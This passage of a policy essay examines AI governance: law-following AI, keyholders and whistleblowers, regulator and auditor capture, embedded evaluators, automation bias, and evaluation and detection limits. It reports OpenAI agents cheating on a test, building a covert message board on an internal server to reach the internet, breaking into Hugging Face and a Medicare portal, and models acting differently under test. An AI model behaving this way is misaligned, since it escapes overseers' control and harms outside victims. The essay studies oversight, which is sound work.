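The most direct remedy is an AI that will not carry out a coup. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should obey core parts of the law, such as constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for order otherwise. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employer and indifferent to the law. Soldiers already have a similar duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders.

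Machines might be better than soldiers at refusing to take part in a coup. Identical copies of a model tend to behave alike, which is a disadvantage when they serve as independent monitors but helps here. If one general refuses, a plotter can look for another, but if every robot runs a model that refuses, trying a different robot won't help.

The designers would have to decide what counts as unlawful. Firing on a parliament clearly does, but the slower route to power consists mostly of acts that are harder to judge. Two American courts considered largely the same facts about Anthropic and disagreed on whether the government had violated the Constitution, and an AI in the field would have to judge such questions in seconds. Rulers can also change the law first. Hitler's government got the Reichstag to pass the Enabling Act in March 1933, after arresting or driving out many of the deputies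 who would have opposed it, and could then make laws without parliament. An AI that followed statutes literally might have obeyed the new government's laws. If it were designed to consider whether the vote had been fair, it would be making a political judgement, and people would again have to trust its values.

A narrow rule avoids some of this. The AI could refuse a short list of acts, such as using force against legislators or judges, or helping to hide a loyalty in another AI, and leave doubtful cases to people. The rule would miss much gradual abuse, but it would be easier to test and harder to dispute.

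Whoever controls an AI's training can also remove its refusal to follow unlawful orders. A project leader who wants an AI without that refusal only has to fine-tune a private copy, so a law-following AI protects people only if somebody guards the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and checks which version is running. Customers may also object to an AI that can refuse orders. Pentagon officials feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives, and the appeals court found the fear reasonable. On paper, an AI that refused only unlawful orders would be compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". But after that ruling, a supplier who offers one takes a risk, because the department can exclude the supplier without showing that it acted with malice.

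### Several keyholders

The refusal could instead come from people. A rule could require several officials to approve any retraining of a military AI, or any order to use force inside the country, just as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. The nuclear safeguard is limited, though, because the two-person rule governs only how officers carry out a launch, and the American president can order one alone.

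Keyholders are useful only if the person they restrain can't replace them. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order that same evening. The refusals still mattered because they helped cause a public outcry that hastened the end of Nixon's presidency, but an AI-enabled coup might leave no time for one. Congress, the courts and the military should therefore each appoint some of the keyholders, and the AI should do nothing new while a post is vacant.

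This would slow things down, and commanders would resist it most for weapons that have to react in seconds. Requiring several keys to change what an AI will obey seems more practical than requiring them for each order. Retraining takes days or weeks anyway, and a hidden loyalty has to be introduced at that stage.

### Whistleblowers

Keyholders can approve a change only if they know about it. A corrupt project leader would not tell them, but his engineers might. In 2025, California passed a law that forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Such protection requires few resources, and it could also deter a plotter, who would have to keep his secret from everyone with access to the training data.

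Whistleblowing will probably become less useful as AI improves. A project that needs hundreds of researchers gives many people a chance to notice something odd, but if AI systems do most of the research, only a handful of people, all chosen by the leader, may be in a position to notice. Secrecy laws make the problem worse in a government project, where an engineer who goes to the newspapers may go to prison. Legislators could give such engineers a protected route to a committee that includes members of the opposition. They could also require projects to keep logs that neither the staff nor the AI can alter, so that a report doesn't rest on one person's word. The committee would need the power to stop the project while it investigates, because otherwise its findings could come too late to prevent a coup.

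## Can regulators and auditors stay independent of AI companies?

A committee that can stop an AI project is of little use if the project's owners can win it over. The owners may not need bribes, because honest people can be captured too.

### How an industry captures its regulator

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who made it famous in a 1971 article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. An established industry has good reason to want the state's help, because the state can hand out money and forbid people to compete.

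The public tends to lose this contest because it is large. Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups organise more easily than big ones (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $100 million a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain $1.5 billion a year and the companies would lose $500 million. But each company would spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon writing to Congress over $5. If the danger is that AI kills people, the public has far more at stake, but a small chance of disaster at an unknown date may still get less attention than a definite, immediate cost.

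Money is the most visible form of influence. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to help candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group. That spring, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reported another round of funding for AI-related committees.

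People also move between government and industry. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy it, even without a job offer. In a brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private employers pay more. A regulator short of experts has to ask the companies how their systems work, and von Knebel warns that this invites "informational capture". Companies can influence a regulator without lying, by choosing which facts to present first and which risks to make sound far-fetched.

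The last channel of influence is a shared outlook. Officials who spend their days with clever, friendly people from one industry may come to see its problems as those people do. This kind of influence is the hardest to forbid because it can occur without anyone doing anything improper.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others, and supplying default standards and measurements. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the deference that a company's status can win from officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

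The counts show how many of the 17 experts raised each channel, not how often it works, and people who know the same field may share some of its assumptions. The interviews also took place before the largest AI election committees existed, so campaign money would probably feature more heavily today. Still, more experts raised agenda-setting than any other channel, and a ban on gifts or a limit on donations would do nothing about it. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government and civil society and funding it independently. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and argues for binding rules for dealings between officials and companies.

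### Is capture overstated?

Stigler's generalisation has large exceptions, and a critic writing in ProMarket says Stigler "overclaims". Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although many of the companies that the old rules protected fought to keep them. If those industries had controlled their regulators as firmly as the theory suggests, they should have succeeded.

A milder version is more plausible. Conversable Economist (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Drug companies have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which a big company can afford more easily than a small one. On this account, the American banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but drove many small ones out of business. If complying with an AI safety law cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue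 for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 50% for one with revenue of $10 million.

Some critics conclude that large AI companies want safety rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, because they will turn to self-interested dominant companies for advice. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that a policy agenda dominated by possible harms gives industry lobbyists room to distort the resulting rules. These are good reasons to worry about who drafts a law, but weaker reasons to have no law, because a large company can also benefit from being left alone. Legislators can address much of the problem of compliance costs by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

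*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups besides AI companies have an interest in capturing an AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might use it to keep out a technology that threatens their incomes. A regulator captured by lawyers might tightly restrict AI that drafts wills but ignore AI that escapes its developer's control.

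The word "capture" therefore covers opposite outcomes. Stigler had in mind rules that keep newcomers out, while the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues worried mainly about missing or weak rules, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Anyone who dislikes a policy can call it captured, whether it tightens or loosens the rules. Anthropic and Brockman have funded rival groups, so each side can also accuse the other of buying the law it wants. It is easier to establish how far an overseer depends on a company, by asking who chooses, pays and informs the overseer, and who can dismiss him. In an experiment in India, researchers changed several of these arrangements at once and measured the effects.

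### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who would visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

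Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that this system had largely broken down. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost up to 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors skipped some of the measurements. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just under the limit, where they would not attract attention.

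The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new four-part system.

The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that a plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

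Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly on the plants that couldn't hire or fire them.

Six months after the last audit, pollution at the plants under the new system was also lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants differ from one another). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, and honest reports exposed the dirtiest plants to those penalties.

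The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say exactly how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably would not have been enough. They estimated that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only about 21,000, so the average auditor would have made more money by keeping the extra fee and inventing the numbers. The re-checks made that risky. The experiment also fits the theory of collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise, because random assignment and re-checks both make such collusion less worthwhile.

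### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to apply to AI. A government could charge the large AI companies a fee and pay the auditors from the proceeds. Someone other than the company could also choose the auditor, although random assignment would be less useful with so few candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI model in any depth. A company that faced the same three evaluators every year could win favour with all of them.

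Re-checks are harder for AI because nobody has an instrument that measures a model's hidden aims, whereas two teams of engineers can put the same instrument into the same pipe and compare readings. Two competent teams might disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its developers, and a regulator couldn't tell which team deserved the bonus. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Gujarat's audits had a mild form of this problem, because plants knew the date in advance and could run their filters that day.

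An AI model is easier to retest than a river. If the company keeps the exact version of the model and the logs of what it did, a second team can repeat a test months later under the same conditions. That team could at least catch an evaluator who never ran the test or left out a bad result, which is the kind of cheating that Duflo and colleagues found. Repeating the test would not help if both teams used the same inadequate test.

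An AI evaluator may also learn things that would help a competitor build a similar product, whereas a plant had little to lose commercially if an auditor learned how much waste it discharged. AI companies therefore have a legitimate reason to control what evaluators see and publish, but the same controls can hide embarrassing findings.

The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that imposed penalties. Likewise, an honest report about an AI model won't protect people unless someone has to act on it.

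### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators at his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching promise of "employee-like access". Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. An embedded evaluator could follow a model's training, read internal records and question staff.

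Evaluators had been in a weak position. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators got two days at OpenAI's offices and then two more visits, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

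Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it has a partnership to protect. The arrangement otherwise matches the one that failed in Gujarat, where audited companies chose and paid their auditors.

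Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. This gives the least freedom to criticise to the evaluators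 with the least established reputations. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them good choices but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

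Transluce's terms with OpenAI protect its independence in some ways and limit it in others. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. It has editorial control over its report, can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will give that committee the complete findings. But OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed before publication. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public most needs an auditor for these models, because outsiders cannot test them on their own, but it will learn the least about them.

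Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it risky for an employee to approach them with something awkward to report. OpenAI told NPR, which produced the report, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

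OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Balesni also said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will hear less from them, whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were.

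Nonprofits that take no fee avoid the most obvious conflict, but a company can reward them in other ways, such as by granting access. An evaluator without access has little to publish, which makes it harder to attract donors and staff. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce's staff will therefore write their first report while Transluce is waiting to learn how much access it will get next time. They may well be scrupulous, but many auditors in Gujarat became honest as soon as honest reports no longer lost them business, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their characters.

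Both Transluce and Apollo can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected their conclusions. This is probably the best feature of the agreements, because a company that refuses everything will look bad. The auditors in Gujarat did not regularly disclose this kind of information. Disclosure is less useful when refusals are routine. Every AI company has real trade secrets, so a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld a document for commercial reasons can't tell whether it contains a trade secret or evidence of misconduct.

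### The White House Accord

Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

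The Accord extends outside assessment to companies that had not joined Amodei's and Altman's pledges in September, but it does little to make auditors independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. They choose their auditors, designate the board committees that receive the audits, and face no legal penalty for ignoring them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

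Making audits compulsory would not be enough by itself. Gujarat required its plants to be audited from the start, and a plant that skipped an audit risked closure, but the plants bought cheap audits that made them look good.

### A promise to pause

Competition can lead an AI company to weaken a voluntary safety promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have before it builds more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a rewritten version had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stopped while less careful ones continued, the world might end up less safe.

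That reasoning has some force. Hibbard raised the same difficulty about an honest team whose AI shuts itself down while other groups carry on. But a company under commercial pressure would also be glad to believe it. Suppose two companies are equally far along, and each would rate the outcome at 3 if both paused, 1 if neither did, 4 if only its rival paused and 0 if only it did. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1, though both would prefer 3. Good intentions don't remove the problem unless they change how the companies rate these outcomes.

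The new condition can bind only one company at a time, because two companies can't both be well ahead. In a close race it binds nobody, and that is when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic still uses outside checks. Its rewritten policy relies more on published risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. But a reviewer can only criticise a decision to continue, which the old pledge would have prevented if Anthropic had kept it.

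The change also bears on who can dismiss the overseer, because a company that polices itself can repeal a rule as soon as it becomes burdensome. Anthropic at least gave up its pledge in public, where people could object. This does not prove that no company will ever pause on its own, but it is a bad sign for the Accord, since Anthropic had emphasized safety more than most of its rivals.

### Public authorities

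Governments can give an overseer money and powers that the companies do not control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the arrangements in force in 2026, this one is closest to Gujarat's reform, because a public body can both choose the examiner and punish the company.

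The European Commission's independence from AI companies has limits. It has to compete with them for the same experts, and it still gets most of its information from documents they write. Companies can also put pressure on the Commission through their own government. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology firms.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into the AI industry. It can compel companies to hand over documents, and no AI company pays its staff or appoints its commissioners. But the president does appoint the commissioners, and in March 2025 Trump removed the two Democrats. He has also praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. Even if the FTC is independent of the companies, it might go easy on them if the president wanted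 it to.

California can act separately. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, and an elected attorney general has his own reasons to dramatize them. But a lawsuit can force a company to produce records it would not show an evaluator, and OpenAI can't end the case by declining to renew a contract.

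California legislators have also tried to regulate the auditors. Bill AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have had AI auditors register with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar exchange. Licensed private bodies could probably hire experts faster than a ministry can. But if developers can choose among them, the bodies have a reason to compete by being lenient, and the state would have to withdraw licences often enough to deter this. Gujarat could also strike off dishonest auditors, but almost a third of the readings there were still false.

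| Overseer | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | How does it get information? | Who can end its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The plant | The plant | Announced visits | The plant |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Announced visits, with surprise re-checks by others | The researchers or the regulator |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Access that Anthropic grants | Anthropic |
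| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, apart from computing and equipment | Access that OpenAI grants | OpenAI, by not renewing the pilot |
| Auditors under the Accord | Each company | Left open | Access that each company grants | Each company |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | The EU budget | Legal demands, backed by fines | The European Parliament |
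| FTC | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Legal demands | The president, by removing commissioners |
| California's attorney general | Voters | The state | Court-ordered disclosure | Voters or the courts |

The public authorities do better than the private evaluators in every column, but they have fewer people who can read a training log. The evaluators have that skill but depend on the companies for everything they see. A government could combine the strengths of both by charging the companies a fee, assigning evaluators from an approved list, giving those evaluators a legal right to any records they request, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. The companies would still have legitimate secrets, so a judge or an official with the right clearance could review disputed records. The main obstacle is the shortage of evaluators. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four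 evaluators, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, and few public bodies could offer even a small fraction of that.

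## Can human overseers keep up with the systems they watch?

An auditor with secure funding and full access still has to understand what they see early enough for somebody to act on it. A reviewer may approve work without properly checking it. An evaluator may run out of tests hard enough to show what a model can do. A company or government may take so long to notice an incident, or to bring a law into force, that the systems have already changed.

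### Reviewers who trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of aviation and monitoring work found that people overlook problems the system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a strict way to measure the second kind of error, which is to count the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

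Many governments rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for this. In a typical case, a judge decides whether to follow a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them. He also thought the policies do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the vendor shift blame to a junior official. He wanted agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before they use it.

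The experimental results are more mixed than his conclusion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on their own kind of work and found a much weaker effect. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks. Some of the bias may therefore come from participants' lack of interest in the task.

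The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Employers could make corrections easier or allow more time for them, but they probably bought the AI to save time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, though a tired overseer may be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names no other cognitive bias and that its legislative history does not explain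 why. They argue that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. For example, the provider may have designed an interface that makes corrections tedious, while the organisation using it sets a workload that leaves no time for them.

More accurate systems may make reviewers less alert. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of cases go wrong. A better AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, but its reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 30% of the mistakes, so 0.7% of cases go wrong. In this invented example, the public is better off with the second AI, and for ordinary mistakes that is what matters. But the second reviewer would also miss 70% of the rare cases in which the AI did something disastrous, and people want an overseer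 for an AGI mainly because of those cases.

### What happened to code review

Programmers have more experience than most people of reviewing an AI's work. They usually submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

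The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
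| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The software did not obviously get worse. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%, and developers did not reverse a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence of how well anyone was reviewing. A high merge rate may only mean reviewers have become lenient. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices it causes trouble, but a subtle security hole may cause none until an attacker finds it. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have labelled its safer changes as AI-authored more often than its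 risky ones.

The earlier system was not especially careful either, since people already approved half of all changes without comment. But that share held steady while the share of changes with written comments nearly halved, so people were reviewing fewer of the changes and commenting in a smaller share of their reviews. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The overload therefore seems to have weakened the review of all changes, not only of those that AI wrote.

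The pattern in public code is similar but not uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may come from a small number of very active people. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these pull requests through faster and with less scrutiny than core project members did.

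The finding about AI developers is more worrying because their code may help train or contain the next model. A person who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty, or an AI that had acquired one, would look for code changes that nobody reads.

### Evaluators without hard enough tests

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. The best models of early 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

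To measure a model's time horizon, an evaluator needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), and models came to complete most of them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the later set run 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a model completed three of those five, its true success rate on tasks that long could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

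Estimates were imprecise even before models reached that point. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also warns that a horizon measures how much human labor an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

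Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. Having three experts each complete twenty 160-hour tasks would take 9,600 hours in total, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. A horizon that doubled every four months would grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months. METR can save money by estimating task lengths instead of timing people, but it then has less reason to trust the result.

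In November 2026 METR published new results in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take much longer and some open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks with a clear test of success, but models were weaker where they had to use judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

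A test that a model nearly always passes is a poor basis for a safety rule. Passing shows that the model is at least as capable as the test requires, but a regulator usually wants to know that its capability doesn't exceed some limit. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so good behavior in an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use.

The models also change while evaluators are studying them. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October,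 so evaluators had a new one to understand every month or two.

Someone who tested only the public models might have missed the change. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public results could reasonably be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. He also quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Outsiders therefore have to take those conclusions partly on trust, even though METR had unusually good access.

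### How long OpenAI took to notice

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long detection can take. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to 12 May, when one of OpenAI's agents left a note for others on an internal server that stored software packages. The agents turned the server into a message board and used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later responded to an outage did not know about the message board or see what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

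On 4 July the agents' activity took the server down. The security team began investigating on 5 July and had rebuilt the server by 8 July, incidentally wiping the message board. Agents built a new board and regained internet access the same day, then broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

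The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

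| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim discovers it unaided | Yes, and discloses it on 16 July | No |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July, 9 days after the break-in | By 12 August, about 8 weeks after |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July, 10 days after | 10 September, 12 weeks after |

The Australian government then added delays. OpenAI had emailed an address for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The government's nine days were slow, but OpenAI had already known for at least four weeks. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted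 to understand the facts first, and called this "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

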